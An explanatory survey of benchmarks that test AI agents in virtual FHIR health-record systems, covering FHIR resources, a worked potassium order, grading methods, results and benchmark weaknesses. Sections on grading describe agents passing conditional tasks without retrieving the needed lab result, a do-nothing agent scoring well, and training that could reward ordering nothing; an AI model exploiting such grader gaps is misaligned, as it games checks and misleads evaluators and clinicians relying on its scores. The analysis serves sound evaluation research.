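# Testing AI agents in realistic virtual health-record systems built on FHIR

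## Health records, FHIR and what it means to test an agent inside them

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software and database a hospital or clinic uses to keep patients' charts and place orders. A chart holds a patient's personal details, diagnoses, allergies, medications, vaccinations, laboratory results, vital signs, doctors' notes, imaging and billing data. When a doctor wants a blood test, a drug or a referral, they enter an order in the EHR, and the laboratory, the pharmacy or another clinic receives it. Since 2025, several research groups have built working copies of these systems, filled them with the records of real or invented patients, and had AI agents work in them. An agent here is a language model that calls software tools and uses the results to choose its next step. Most of these test systems exchange data through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources, pronounced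 "fire"), a standard that commercial record software also supports.

Much of the interest in such agents comes from the amount of clerical work in medicine. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that physicians spend roughly 27% of their time on direct clinical care and the rest on documentation and administration. *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements* (Patel, Richwine and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 23% of US family physicians surveyed in 2024 had no substantial burden from after-hours documentation, insurers' prior authorization or searching for information held elsewhere. An agent that could look up results, prepare orders and file referrals would take over some of this work. But it could also order the wrong drug or place an order for the wrong patient, so there is good reason to test it on a copy of the record system first.

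### Why hospitals adopted FHIR

Patel and colleagues found that the share of US hospitals with a certified EHR rose from 9% in 2008 to 99% in 2024, while the share among physicians rose from 17% to 91%. Having an EHR did not by itself let a hospital read another hospital's records. Vendors structured their databases differently and hospitals customised them, so two systems could often exchange a lab result only after someone had built a connection between them. In a 2025 survey, hospitals still reported custom interfaces among the obstacles to exchange.

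FHIR replaces many of these one-off connections with a shared one. HL7 International, the standards organisation behind it, took up the first draft in 2011. The standard specifies the format of the data and the web requests that programs use to read or write it, so a program written for one FHIR system has a fair chance of working with another.

Regulation drove much of FHIR's adoption. The 21st Century Cures Act requires makers of certified record software to publish interfaces that others can use "without special effort", and ONC (2020), the federal office that runs the certification programme, chose FHIR as the standard for them. Software makers had such interfaces ready well before the deadline of 31 December 2022, according to Fox's *Most vendors now using APIs to expand EHR functionality, says ONC*. By 2024, 71% of hospitals gave patients access to their data through a standards-based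 interface such as FHIR. To share data with outside software, though, hospitals still relied more often on proprietary interfaces or other methods, as ONC's *Hospital Use of APIs to Enable Data Sharing* (2026) shows.

The 2020 requirement covers only reading, so an agent that has to place an order depends on FHIR's write operations, which the requirement leaves out. In October 2026, ONC's final rule *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) listed moving "beyond read-only interactions" among the priorities for future requirements.

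### Resources, references and codes

FHIR divides a patient's chart into small typed records called resources. A Patient resource holds personal details. An Observation holds one measurement, such as a lab value or a blood pressure. A Condition records a diagnosis, a MedicationRequest records a medication order, a ServiceRequest records an order for a test or a referral, and a DocumentReference points to a document such as a clinical note. A FHIR server is a program that stores these resources and answers requests to read or write them.

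Resources refer to one another. An Observation identifies its patient by a reference such as `Patient/example`, the address of another resource. In *FHIR-AgentBench*, Lee, Bach and colleagues (2025) contrast this graph of nested records with the flat tables of a conventional database. In the graph, one clinical question can take several retrievals, each following a link found in the previous one. For example, under HL7's *Resource MedicationRequest*, which defines the resource type for medication orders, the drug may appear as a code inside the order or as a reference to a separate Medication resource. If it is a reference, an agent that reads only the order doesn't get the drug's name and has to make another request.

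Hospitals use different names for the same thing, so resources also carry codes from shared dictionaries. LOINC covers lab tests and other measurements; its code 2823-3 means potassium in serum. SNOMED CT is a much broader vocabulary of clinical terms, and Jiang and colleagues use one of its codes for an orthopaedic surgery referral. ICD-10 classifies diagnoses, and CPT codes identify procedures on American medical bills. For drugs, the National Drug Code (NDC) identifies a particular packaged product on the US market, while RxNorm identifies the drug itself. In HL7's *Medication Request Example*, the RxNorm code 1187314 stands for a Tylenol PM pill.

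Real charts also contain local codes. In the data that Jiang and colleagues used, magnesium is coded as "MG" and blood glucose as "GLU", which a model could not be sure of from medical knowledge alone. They supply such facts in a context note beside each instruction, assuming that a hospital's EHR administrators would maintain the note in practice.

### One potassium result, one order

A task from MedAgentBench shows how these pieces fit together. A clinician asks the agent to check a patient's most recent potassium and, if it is below a threshold, to order a replacement. The dosing rule is 10 milliequivalents (mEq) by mouth for every 0.1 mmol/L below 3.5. The agent begins with a read request:

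```
GET [base]/Observation?patient=example&code=2823-3&_sort=-date&_count=1
```

GET is the web's ordinary verb for fetching, and `[base]` stands for the server's address. The filters follow the question mark: this patient, this LOINC code, newest first, one result. The server answers with a Bundle, a wrapper around whatever resources matched. The sample record in HL7's *Observation serum potassium* has a value of 5.4 mmol/L, inside the normal range of 3.5 to 5.5. Shortened, with a new date and the value lowered to 3.2 so that there is something to treat, it would come back like this:

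```
{
  "resourceType": "Bundle",
  "type": "searchset",
  "entry": [{
    "resource": {
      "resourceType": "Observation",
      "id": "serum-potassium",
      "status": "final",
      "code": { "coding": [{ "code": "2823-3",
                             "display": "Potassium SerPl-sCnc" }] },
      "subject": { "reference": "Patient/example" },
      "effectiveDateTime": "2023-11-13",
      "valueQuantity": { "value": 3.2, "unit": "mmol/L" }
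    }
  }]
}
```

The shortfall is 0.3 mmol/L, or three steps of 0.1, so the rule gives 30 mEq. To place the order the agent sends a write request, which uses the verb POST and carries the new resource in its body:

```
POST [base]/MedicationRequest

{
  "resourceType": "MedicationRequest",
  "status": "active",
  "intent": "order",
  "medicationCodeableConcept": {
    "coding": [{ "code": "40032-917-01",
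                 "display": "Replacement potassium, oral" }]
  },
  "subject": { "reference": "Patient/example" },
  "authoredOn": "2023-11-13",
  "reasonReference": [{ "reference": "Observation/serum-potassium" }],
  "dosageInstruction": [{ "text": "30 mEq by mouth, once" }]
}
```

Release 4 of FHIR requires only the status, intent, medication and subject in a medication order. The reference to the potassium result is optional, though it lets a later reader see why the drug was ordered. If the request succeeds, the server replies "201 Created" and gives the address of the new resource. Under HL7's interface rules, the server returns an error if the request is malformed or breaks one of that server's business rules. A "201" confirms only that the server stored the order, and a server without programmed dosing limits will store an order for 300 mEq just as it would one for 30.

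Agents can also make mistakes when reading records. A search that matches nothing still succeeds and returns an empty Bundle, so an agent that used the wrong code gets the same reply as one whose patient never had the test. Servers may also split long results into pages, and an agent that stops after the first page may miss the value it needs.

An order for a drug also doesn't mean the patient has taken it. HL7 has separate resource types for ordering a drug (MedicationRequest), supplying it (MedicationDispense) and giving it (MedicationAdministration). An order with the status "draft" instead of "active" is unfinished, perhaps awaiting a doctor's signature. A grader that ignored the status field would treat a draft order the same as an active one.

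### The agent's loop and the test around it

The program that connects a model to the server is fairly simple. In *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), the model receives the instruction and the entire history each round. It may write out some reasoning before it names one or more tools and their arguments, such as a lab search with a patient number and a LOINC code. The program runs the calls, adds the results to the history and starts the next round. The loop ends when the model gives a final response, reaches the step limit or triggers a safeguard, such as the one against getting stuck. Tasks take 27 tool calls on average. Jiang and colleagues allow at most eight rounds, and in each one the agent sends a GET request, sends a POST request or finishes.

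Charts are too long to hand over whole at the start, though that would be simpler. In Lee and colleagues' data, a full patient record written out as FHIR text averages about 3 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), more than the models could take in at once.

Liu and colleagues formalise the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting on incomplete information. It has seven components, (S, A, T, O, Ω, I, C). S contains the possible states, where a state is everything in the record plus whatever the agent has added. A is the set of actions, here 14 tool calls. The transition function T gives the next state from the present state and the action:

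s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)

T is deterministic. A write request changes the state, and a read request leaves it unchanged. O contains the possible observations, and the function Ω determines which of them the agent gets. I is the instruction, and C is the set of checks used for grading. The agent chooses its action a_t based on I and the earlier observations o_1, …, o_{t−1}. It never sees the state s_t directly, so it can fail by not requesting the information it needs. Only the agent's actions change the state, so no new result arrives overnight and no colleague cancels an order.

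Such a test needs records, tools, a task, a grader and a reset. The records sit on the server, which in several of these projects is the open-source program HAPI FHIR, and the tools are functions that send requests to it. The task is an instruction in ordinary language. It has to state the current date and time, such as 10:15 on 13 November 2023, because the charts stop at some date in the past and "the last 24 hours" would otherwise have no clear meaning.

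Grading an agent's answer to a question mostly means comparing it with a stored answer. For orders, the most reliable method is a state check, in which a script queries the server afterwards for a resource with the right patient, drug and dose, regardless of what the agent said it did. Designers may divide a longer task into checkpoints and score each separately. For free text, they usually use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Lee and colleagues used one to grade answers to questions about charts, and it agreed with human judgement on 97% of 500 samples. That result is reassuring for dates and lab values, but it is little evidence of how well a judge would grade a page of treatment advice, where two doctors might disagree.

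Papers in this field often report overall results as pass@1, the share of tasks an agent completes in a single attempt, or pass^3, the share it completes in all of three attempts. The two can differ widely. An agent with an independent 80% chance of completing a task on each attempt will succeed three times in a row only 51% of the time (0.8³).

The server must be reset between tasks so that an order one agent writes into a chart isn't there for the next agent. Liu and colleagues start a fresh container, an isolated copy of the server, for every task. Jiang and colleagues' server needed around 90 seconds to start, which would take seven and a half hours per model over 300 tasks run one after another. They instead sent only read requests to the server. When an agent issued a POST request, their program checked that the content was readable, reported success to the agent and kept the text for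 grading, so no order reached the chart.

### Where the patients come from

Two Stanford tests, MedAgentBench and PhysicianBench, use the STAnford Research Repository (STARR), a data warehouse of de-identified records from real patients, linked to the EHR systems of Stanford Health Care. De-identification removes names, record numbers, phone numbers and addresses and shifts each patient's dates. Jiang and colleagues then filled the gaps with invented names and with fake record numbers in Stanford's format. They also made the charts neater than the ones Stanford doctors see by keeping only six kinds of vital sign, dropping diagnoses with missing fields and procedures without codes, and leaving out drugs ordered "as needed".

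To further protect privacy, Liu and colleagues changed demographic details and some clinical values in ways meant to preserve the medical meaning, and had physicians verify the result. When records come from real people, privacy remains a concern even after the first round of de-identification.

MIMIC-IV is a public research dataset of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It is also available in FHIR form, so test builders don't have to convert it. Lee and colleagues use its demo version, an openly licensed sample that researchers may run through both commercial and open models. The data keep much of their original inconsistency, so the same sedative can appear as "Lorazepam" or "LORazepam". Shifted dates put admissions in the 2100s. Anyone can download the sample, so other groups can repeat an experiment on the same patients, but some of it may also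 have been in a model's training data.

Synthea, software that Walonoski and colleagues described in 2018, generates invented patients with medical histories. A team can publish every record without risking anyone's privacy. Designers also control what goes into each chart, so they can be more certain of the right answer than real charts usually allow. Lee and colleagues object that tests built on Synthea miss the difficulties of real records, such as thousands of events per patient and missing or unstandardised terms. Liu and colleagues make a similar objection to fully synthetic records in general, saying they typically lack the combinations of illnesses and the irregularities of real patients. Both groups built on real data and were arguing for its use, but their objection is concrete. An agent that sees each drug under only one standard name is not tested on variants such as "LORazepam".

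### Tests before 2025

For years, medical AI was usually tested on benchmarks such as MedQA and MedMCQA, which use multiple-choice questions like those in medical licensing and entrance exams. Jiang and colleagues point out that by 2025 models had little room left to improve on them. A model that does well knows, for example, how to treat low potassium when given the relevant facts in a paragraph, but it has not had to find the test result, notice that it is three weeks old, or enter an order.

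Another line of work had models answer questions by querying databases. MIMICSQL, from 2020, has 10,000 artificial questions about the patients in MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV, and the model must translate each into SQL, the common language for querying tables. EHRSQL followed in 2022 with 24,411 questions based on what more than 200 healthcare workers said they wanted to know. EHRAgent gave language models a code-writing interface for similar work. These tests were tied to the table layouts of particular databases and only involved reading data. Soni and colleagues had already tested question answering over FHIR data in 2020, using 966 questions and patients from Synthea.

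AgentClinic instead has a model play the doctor and question a simulated patient over several turns before making a diagnosis. Liu and colleagues report that accuracy could fall to a tenth of its level on the static version of the same problems, which is strong evidence that exam scores do not carry over to a setting where the model must gather the facts itself. But AgentClinic has no EHR and gives the model nothing to order. None of these tests let a model read a chart and then place an order through the interface that record software supports. Jiang and colleagues built MedAgentBench, the first FHIR environment of this kind, to fill that gap.

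### Closeness to deployment and its costs

"Realistic" appears in the subtitles of both MedAgentBench and FHIR-AgentBench, and it does not mean the same thing in each. For Jiang and colleagues it is mainly a matter of real patient profiles behind a standard interface. Lee and colleagues add authentic questions. Liu and colleagues compare tests by whether they have an EHR with production-standard interfaces, long tasks, verifiable execution, a range of specialties and validation by clinicians. These criteria have no separate place for the other people an agent would deal with in a hospital, or for the rules it would have to obey. Closeness to deployment, meaning how far a test matches the conditions of a working hospital, has at least six parts:

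| Part | Far from a hospital | Close to a hospital | Costs most likely to rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | A short invented case | Long, irregular charts of real patients | Privacy, building |
| Interface | Text pasted into a prompt, or a database file | A FHIR server, or the screens that staff use | Building, running |
| Tasks | One lookup or one order | A consultation whose later steps depend on earlier ones | Expert labour, running, scoring |
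| Consequences of actions | A program checks the order and discards it | The order changes the chart and what happens next | Building, running |
| Other people | None | Patients, colleagues and insurers who reply | Running, scoring, reproducibility |
| Rules | Only the instruction | Hospital policy, permissions, insurers' criteria | Expert labour, building |

A test can be realistic in some ways but not others. MedAgentBench uses real patients' records and a real FHIR server, but its orders have no consequences. Soni and colleagues used FHIR data, none of which came from real patients.

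Expert labour is mostly doctors' time. Two physicians wrote the 300 tasks in MedAgentBench, and a panel of 11 reviewed the 100 longer tasks in PhysicianBench over several rounds. The time and model fees needed to run a test grow faster than the number of steps. The model receives the full history at every turn, so a task with twice as many steps of similar size means about four times as much text to process, though fees rise less if the provider discounts the repeated text.

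A script can determine whether an order for 30 mEq exists, but judging whether a consultation note is sound takes a doctor or an LLM judge, and either can be wrong. Results are hardest to reproduce when a language model plays the patient or the insurer, because it may answer the same question differently on the next run, and its maker may withdraw that version. Long tasks also make failures harder to interpret. When an agent fails at a single lookup, the fault is easy to find, but when a task with 27 tool calls is scored only as a fail, the fault could be in any of them. Locating it takes checkpoints, and someone with medical training has to define and check each one.

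## MedAgentBench: 300 short tasks on a virtual hospital record

MedAgentBench mostly avoids that difficulty by keeping its tasks short. Jiang and colleagues at Stanford released it in January 2025 and later published it in *NEJM AI*. Each task is a single instruction, usually about one patient, and most take only one or two steps. The short tasks made the test cheap to run and fairly easy to score, and other groups soon adopted it. They have since redesigned its agent, written new tasks for it, trained models on it, and planted errors in its transcripts to test whether the grader would detect them.

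### The charts, the functions and the tasks

The environment runs a HAPI FHIR server in a container built with Docker, a common packaging tool. The server holds the charts of 100 de-identified patients, 47 of them female, with an average age of 58. The charts go back about five years. The project page, Stanford ML Group's *What is MedAgentBench?*, breaks down the 785,207 records by type:

| Resource type | Records | Share |
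|---|---|---|
| Observation (lab results and vital signs) | 563,426 | 71.8% |
| Procedure | 124,969 | 15.9% |
| Condition (diagnoses) | 74,821 | 9.5% |
| MedicationRequest (medication orders) | 21,991 | 2.8% |

Each patient has about 7,900 records on average, so an agent has to search for what it needs. The four types account for every record, so the charts contain no doctors' notes, scans or allergy lists. A doctor would normally check for allergies before prescribing, but an agent can't do that here.

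Agents can use nine functions. Six search for patients, lab results, vital signs, procedures, diagnoses and medication orders. The other three record a vital sign, order a medication, and request a service such as a blood test or a referral. In the original version, the agent had to write each web request in full, including the server's address, so a syntax error alone could make it fail a task.

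The 300 tasks fall into ten categories of 30. In half of them, the agent only reads from the chart, for example to find a patient's record number, the latest magnesium result, or the average of recent blood glucose readings. The other half may require the agent to write to the chart. It may have to record a vital sign, refer a patient to orthopaedic surgery, order replacement magnesium or potassium, or order a repeat of an overdue HbA1c test, which reflects average blood sugar over the past few months.

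### The potassium task in full

The full potassium task requires two orders when the patient's level is low. For a patient at 3.2, the agent must order 30 mEq of replacement potassium (10 mEq for each 0.1 below 3.5) and a repeat blood test for 8 a.m. the next day. An agent that makes no mistakes needs four of its eight rounds: one to fetch the result, one to order the drug, one to order the blood test, and one to finish with the answer 3.2. If the result is 4.1, the agent should order nothing and report the value.

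The prompt supplies nearly everything else: the current time, the codes for the lab result, the drug and the repeat test, and the dosing rule itself. Supplying the codes seems fair, since doctors pick drugs by name from a menu and few know the product codes by heart. Supplying the dosing rule helps the agent more, because in a hospital the clinician has to know the rule or find it, and then decide whether it suits this patient. The agent only has to find a number, compare it with a threshold, do a simple calculation and fill in a form correctly. This is clerical work, which is largely what people hope to hand over to such agents, but a good score is weak evidence of medical judgement.

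The rule is also cruder than real practice. It sets no maximum dose, so a potassium of 2.0 would produce an order for 150 mEq, far more than doctors usually give at once. It also ignores kidney function, though patients with failing kidneys can't clear excess potassium. *Don't stop the heart*, a preprint from June 2026, criticizes MedAgentBench for this. A panel of clinicians wrote 20 more complicated cases and a set of dosing principles, and put six questions about each case to GPT-5-Chat. The model's answers were 45% accurate without the principles and 65% accurate with them, but its stated confidence was high every time.

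But the 54 outside clinicians who reviewed those cases agreed with the recommended management only 66.8% of the time. The disagreement makes these more realistic cases harder to grade, because a grader needs a settled answer. Jiang and colleagues' rule may be bad pharmacology, but it clearly gives 30 mEq for a potassium level of 3.2.

### Orders that never reach the chart

The main compromise in MedAgentBench is that the program reports every readable order as successful but never carries it out. This avoids a 90-second server restart before each task. Chen, Postelnik and colleagues' *MedAgentBench v2*, a later revision co-written by three of the original authors, reports times for ten types of task that average about 16 seconds, so restarting the server would take more than five times as long as doing the task. For the twelve models that Jiang and colleagues tested, the restarts alone would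 have taken 90 hours if run one after another.

Later users have benefited from the shortcut too. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) altered the orders in finished transcripts to study how graders respond. The altered transcripts didn't have to be replayed on a server, because the original orders had never changed anything there. *MedicalRSI* (Wang, Palangi and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on an extended version of the test, in rounds of at least 2,860 attempts. A 90-second restart for each attempt would have added about three days of server time to every round.

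MedAgentBench misses some errors and misjudges others because it returns a success message even when a working server would refuse the request. Suppose an agent writes a date in an invalid format. In a hospital, it would get an error message and could try again. In MedAgentBench, if the grading rules check the date, the agent fails for a mistake it might have fixed. If they don't, it passes with an order that would never have reached a pharmacy.

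Agents can't check their own work either. If a careful agent searches the chart to confirm that a drug order went through, it won't find the order and might reasonably place it again. Tasks also can't include amending or cancelling an order the agent has just placed, and no alert appears if a new drug duplicates an old one.

Not carrying out the agent's orders looks like a sensible compromise for tasks this short. The agent usually writes to the record at the very end, so few later steps could be affected by a missing order. The compromise would not work for a consultation in which later steps depend on earlier ones. PhysicianBench includes such consultations, and it carries out the orders.

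### The first results

The best of the twelve models in January 2025 was Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, Anthropic's leading model at the time, which completed 69.67% of the tasks. The published percentages translate into these counts:

| Tasks | Completed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 128 of 150 | 85.33% |
| Acting | 81 of 150 | 54.00% |
| One step | 90 of 90 | 100% |
| Two steps | 98 of 120 | 81.67% |
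| Three or more steps | 21 of 90 | 23.33% |
| All | 209 of 300 | 69.67% |

The success rate drops too steeply on longer tasks to be explained only by errors accumulating over more steps. A model that completes 81.67% of two-step tasks gets each step right about 90% of the time. At that rate, it should complete about 74% of three-step tasks and 44% of tasks that use all eight rounds, but it completed only 23.33% of the longer tasks. Chen and colleagues' later work suggests that some ambiguous instructions and a grader that was strict about how the agent phrased its answers contributed to the drop.

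The potassium task, for example, is ambiguous. After telling the agent to replace potassium if it is low, the instruction continues: "Also pair this order with a morning serum potassium level". Chen and colleagues' agent took this to mean that it should order the blood test even when potassium was normal. The task's designers meant the test to accompany the potassium replacement, so a patient with normal potassium needs neither. Chen and colleagues concede that a human could also have misread the instruction.

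In the HbA1c task, the agent must order a new test if the last result is more than a year old. Some patients have no result. The instruction doesn't cover them, but the grader requires a new order. An agent that doesn't order a test because it reasons that a missing result can't be more than a year old fails the task, though this doesn't clearly show a lack of clinical competence.

### Right answers in the wrong form

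Other failures came from the format of the agent's answer, not its understanding. The grader accepts only the bare value as the final reply. If the stored answer is the number 10, the grader rejects "10" in quotation marks, because a computer treats it as text. It also rejects a full sentence, even an accurate one.

*ART* (2026), a follow-up test with similar tasks, has a clear example. The agent is told to review an elderly man's latest magnesium result and order intravenous replacement if it is low. The result is 1.8 mg/dL and the threshold is 1.7, so no order is due. The agent finds the result, places no order, and replies that the level is within the normal range and replacement is not indicated. The stored answer is the number 1.8 and the word "false", so the grader marks the reply incorrect, even though a doctor would have been satisfied with it.

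Chen and colleagues found the same problem in tasks they had written themselves. One task was to report a patient's average heart rate over the past 6 hours and over the past 12. When a patient had no readings, the agent answered −1, the agreed signal for missing data, but the grader required −1 twice, once for each period.

This strictness is defensible because following a stated format is part of the job, and a sentence may well break a program that expects a number. The case is stronger for orders, since a pharmacy system needs the dose in the right field. But most of the reading tasks imitate a clinician asking a question, and clinicians can read sentences. A single success rate also counts a misplaced quotation mark and a tenfold overdose as the same failure, so it does not show how many of the 91 tasks that Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 failed would have mattered to a patient.

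### A better agent and 300 new tasks

Chen and colleagues tried to fix these problems by changing the agent. They replaced handwritten web requests with ready-made tools, added a calculator, and gave the agent a "finish" tool that puts the answer into the required form. In a new system prompt, they told it to plan and to paraphrase the instruction before acting. With these changes, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, completed 91% of the original tasks.

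They then gave the agent a memory. When it failed a task, a model read the instruction, the agent's answer and the grader's result, and wrote a sentence or two of advice, which stayed in the prompt from then on. They drew this advice from up to five failed tasks in each category and tested the agent on the remaining tasks. The success rate rose to 98%, with every potassium and HbA1c task correct.

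The rise from 69.67% to 98% in a year comes partly from the change of model, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 to GPT-4.1, and partly from adapting the agent to the test. The new system prompt includes advice that in an instruction of the form "If X, then do Y, and also do Z", the agent should treat Z as conditional too. The potassium task depends on this reading. The memory for the HbA1c task includes an instruction to treat a missing result as more than a year old, which is the grader's convention rather than a medical fact. The 98% therefore measures how well the agent performs once it has been given the grader's conventions. A hospital might want this kind of adaptation, because it has its own conventions and would rather not explain them repeatedly.

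A fairer estimate comes from the 300 new tasks that Chen and colleagues added to the test. The OpenAI model o3 drafted tasks from the full records of two patients, an internal medicine physician chose the ten most clinically relevant types, and each type became 30 tasks. The person who ran the agent had not seen the tasks before and did not adjust the agent for them. The agent completed 266 of the 300 tasks, or 88.67%.

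These tasks are closer to ward work. In one, the agent must check whether a urinary catheter has been in place for more than 48 hours and, if so, order its removal. In another, it must find every active opioid order and make sure the patient also has naloxone, which reverses an overdose. In a third, if thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH) has been above 10 on two occasions at least a month apart, the agent must start levothyroxine at 25 micrograms a day and order repeat tests in six weeks. A milder result calls only for repeat tests in three months.

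The failures are also more instructive. When asked to stop the older of two duplicate heparin orders, the agent didn't know how. In this environment, an agent cancels an order by posting a new MedicationRequest for the same drug with the status "canceled", but the prompt didn't explain that. When asked to stop all drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm in a particular way, the agent cancelled one order for ondansetron, an anti-sickness drug, but missed another that had no code and named the drug only in free text. Missing that order could hurt a patient, and it happened because the chart was as untidy as real charts are.

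Chen and colleagues report average model fees of 1.4 to 6.7 US cents per task, depending on the task type, so a set of 300 would cost roughly nine dollars.

### Passing without looking

Many of the acting tasks are conditional, and if the condition isn't met, the agent should do nothing. An agent that never opened the chart would also do nothing, and the grader might not be able to distinguish it from one that checked the condition.

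Ghafouri's study from November 2026 shows that the original grader sometimes passes agents that skipped a necessary lookup. Two open-weight models, gpt-oss 120B and Qwen3 32B, each attempted 315 tasks twice. These were the original 300 plus 15 new ones that call for magnesium or potassium. The original grader accepted 587 of the 1,260 runs. A stricter program then checked each step of the accepted transcripts and found nine in which the agent was right not to place an order but had never retrieved the lab result needed to justify that decision. The original grader apparently doesn't require agents to report the lab value, since they could hardly report one they hadn't looked up.

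Nine out of 587 is 1.5%, so lucky passes of this kind did little to inflate these two models' scores. Ghafouri also tested the grader directly by planting one error in each of 416 correct transcripts. The grader caught every wrong patient, tenfold dosing error, wrong unit and wrong code, as well as every false claim that an order had been placed. But it accepted all 38 transcripts in which Ghafouri had deleted the lab check and left the order in place. It checks the agent's orders and answers, but not whether the agent had any grounds for them.

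The step-by-step program caught all 38 but missed all 60 wrong codes, because it had no answer key to compare them with. Each kind of check catches errors that the other misses, and a test of this sort could run both with little extra effort.

A more serious weakness is that only three of the 300 original tasks require a medication order, as Ghafouri found. The magnesium and potassium categories contain 60 tasks between them, so in 57 of those no drug is due. An agent that never ordered a drug but did everything else perfectly would score 99%. If the grader treated every idle agent as it treated those nine, an agent that did nothing would pass 57 of the 150 acting tasks, or 38%, compared with 54% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2.

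These categories measure restraint, which is worth measuring when the drug is potassium. They show almost nothing about whether an agent can order a drug correctly when a patient needs it, although the potassium task appears to test that. The little evidence available on this isn't encouraging. Ghafouri needed correct transcripts of medication orders as a starting point and preferred to take them from the two models' own runs, but 32 of the 34 in the final collection had to come from a script because there weren't enough suitable runs.

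The imbalance matters even more when training a model on such tasks, because the easiest thing for the model to learn is to order nothing. To guard against this, Wang and colleagues weight the reward for writing useful advice so that patients who need an order count as much in total as those who don't.

### Reviews and stated limits

In an early published review, *Review of "MedAgentBench"*, Spethmann (2025) of the Charité hospital in Berlin wrote that the test fills a critical gap and called it a robust framework that evaluates AI more accurately than question answering does. Many others have since used the test, which supports the first claim, but Ghafouri's findings make "robust" harder to defend.

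Chen and colleagues are franker about the limits, though many of them worked on the original. They note that some failures came from ambiguous instructions rather than poor reasoning, and that the grading of formats is too rigid. They also complain that the instructions are often too explicit. Doctors don't write out their conditions in full. They say something like "check labs", by which one may mean looking at recent results and another may mean ordering new ones if there are none. Both complaints about the instructions are about context. A colleague who gets a vague instruction can ask what was meant or recall what this doctor wanted last time, whereas the prompt for Chen and colleagues' agent forbids clarifying questions.

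They would also like tests with more than one right answer, such as "get me the patient history", which can't be graded by comparing the answer with a stored value. They recommend that in real use an agent only propose medication orders and leave the decision to a physician. MedAgentBench doesn't include a physician or anyone else for the agent to interact with. All its patients come from one hospital system, and its server lacks the security that a hospital's would have.

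### Does it still tell models apart?

Later scores vary enormously, and the strength of the model explains only part of it:

| Date | Model and set-up | Tasks | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, original agent | Original 300 | 69.67% | Jiang and colleagues |
| Late 2025 | GPT-4.1, new prompt and tools | Original 300 | 91% | Chen and colleagues |
| Late 2025 | GPT-4.1, with memory added | Original categories | 98% | Chen and colleagues |
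| Late 2025 | GPT-4.1, redesigned agent | New 300 | 88.67% | Chen and colleagues |
| November 2026 | gpt-oss 120B | Original 300 plus 15 | 48% | Ghafouri |
| November 2026 | Qwen3 32B | Original 300 plus 15 | 45% | Ghafouri |
| November 2026 | Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 320 tasks of 32 types | 36.9% | Wang and colleagues |
| November 2026 | Qwen3.5-9B, trained, with written procedures | 320 tasks of 32 types | 85.1% | Wang and colleagues |

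The 32 task types in the last two rows are the original ten, Chen and colleagues' ten, and twelve more that Wang and colleagues built from unused drafts. On these, a small model with 9 billion parameters more than doubled its score after it was trained on tasks of the same kind and given short written procedures for each type. A MedAgentBench score therefore means little unless the reader knows the setup around the model and what it was trained on.

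Small and medium-sized models still have plenty of room to improve on the test. A strong model in a good set-up has little room left on the original 300 tasks, because GPT-4.1 reached 98% with help in 2025 and much stronger models have appeared since. The extended version is harder. Wang and colleagues gave two recent frontier models, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, written procedures that their trained 9B model had produced from each one's failures. GPT-6.1-Sol gained 16.8 points and Claude Sonnet 5 gained 23.7, so without the procedures they can't have scored above 83.2% and 76.3%.

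Even frontier models in late 2026 failed a fair share of these short tasks without help. A page or less of text from a far smaller model remedied this by specifying which records to search, what time window to apply, and what to order and when. This suggests that the larger models mostly lacked knowledge of how these workflows run, and perhaps of what the graders expect. They probably didn't lack medical knowledge or the ability to use a FHIR server.

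Researchers increasingly use MedAgentBench to study how agents learn from their mistakes. *GRASP* (2026), for example, divides both versions into separate sets for development, validation and final testing. The benchmark suits this work well because its tasks come in families, run in seconds and have definite answers. It would be much less useful to a hospital choosing between two frontier models, because most of the difference between their scores could be due to who wrote the prompt.

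## FHIR-AgentBench: finding answers in real patients' FHIR records

Lee and colleagues at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science & Technology (KAIST), the health technology company Verily and MIT released FHIR-AgentBench in September 2025. It has 2,931 questions, each about one hospital patient, such as when the patient last had a phosphate test or how many times doctors prescribed famotidine during the last admission. The agent usually has to work out for itself where in the chart the answer is, and it never has to place an order. In MedAgentBench, the prompt supplies the codes to search for, and half of the tasks may call for an order. The best agent in the original FHIR-AgentBench experiments got only half of the answers right.

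### From a database test to FHIR

Lee and colleagues took their questions from EHRSQL-2024, which succeeded EHRSQL and contains 7,454 questions from healthcare workers, each paired with an SQL query that finds the answer in a database. The patients come from a sample of MIMIC-IV in the FHIR format that Bennett, Ulrich and colleagues developed in *MIMIC-IV on FHIR* (2023). The sample covers 100 randomly selected patients, according to PhysioNet's *MIMIC-IV Clinical Database Demo on FHIR 2.1.0*.

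Because the questions already had queries, nobody had to look up thousands of answers by hand. But the queries didn't fit the FHIR records. EHRSQL-2024 uses a tidied copy of MIMIC-IV, with all text in lower case and all dates moved to one fixed year. The FHIR records keep the original mix of spellings, and each patient's dates fall in a different period. Lee and colleagues closed the gap in six steps:

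1. They kept only questions about a single patient that the FHIR records could answer.
2. They restored each patient's own dates. A question about "today" now comes with a note such as "Assume the current time is 2133-12-31 23:59:00".
3. They restored the original, inconsistent spellings of drugs and other terms.
4. They reran the adjusted SQL queries on the raw database to get new answers.
5. They compared questions with answers and added a hint where a query relied on an assumption, for example that "SpO2" refers to entries labelled "oxygen saturation pulse oximetry".
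6. They changed each query once more so that it returned every row the answer depends on, and converted those rows into the IDs of the matching FHIR resources.

The sixth step is the most useful addition because it lists the evidence for every answer in the answer key, so a researcher can see whether an agent failed to find the right records or found them but misread them. A question needs 14.5 resources on average, but four in five need two or fewer. The rest need about 70 on average, and the largest needs 2,257. An agent can't tell from the wording how many resources a question needs, because the same question about another patient may need a very different number.

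About 24% of the questions have an empty answer because the patient never had the test or no doctor prescribed the drug. Lee and colleagues kept these questions because most benchmark designers assume there is always something to find.

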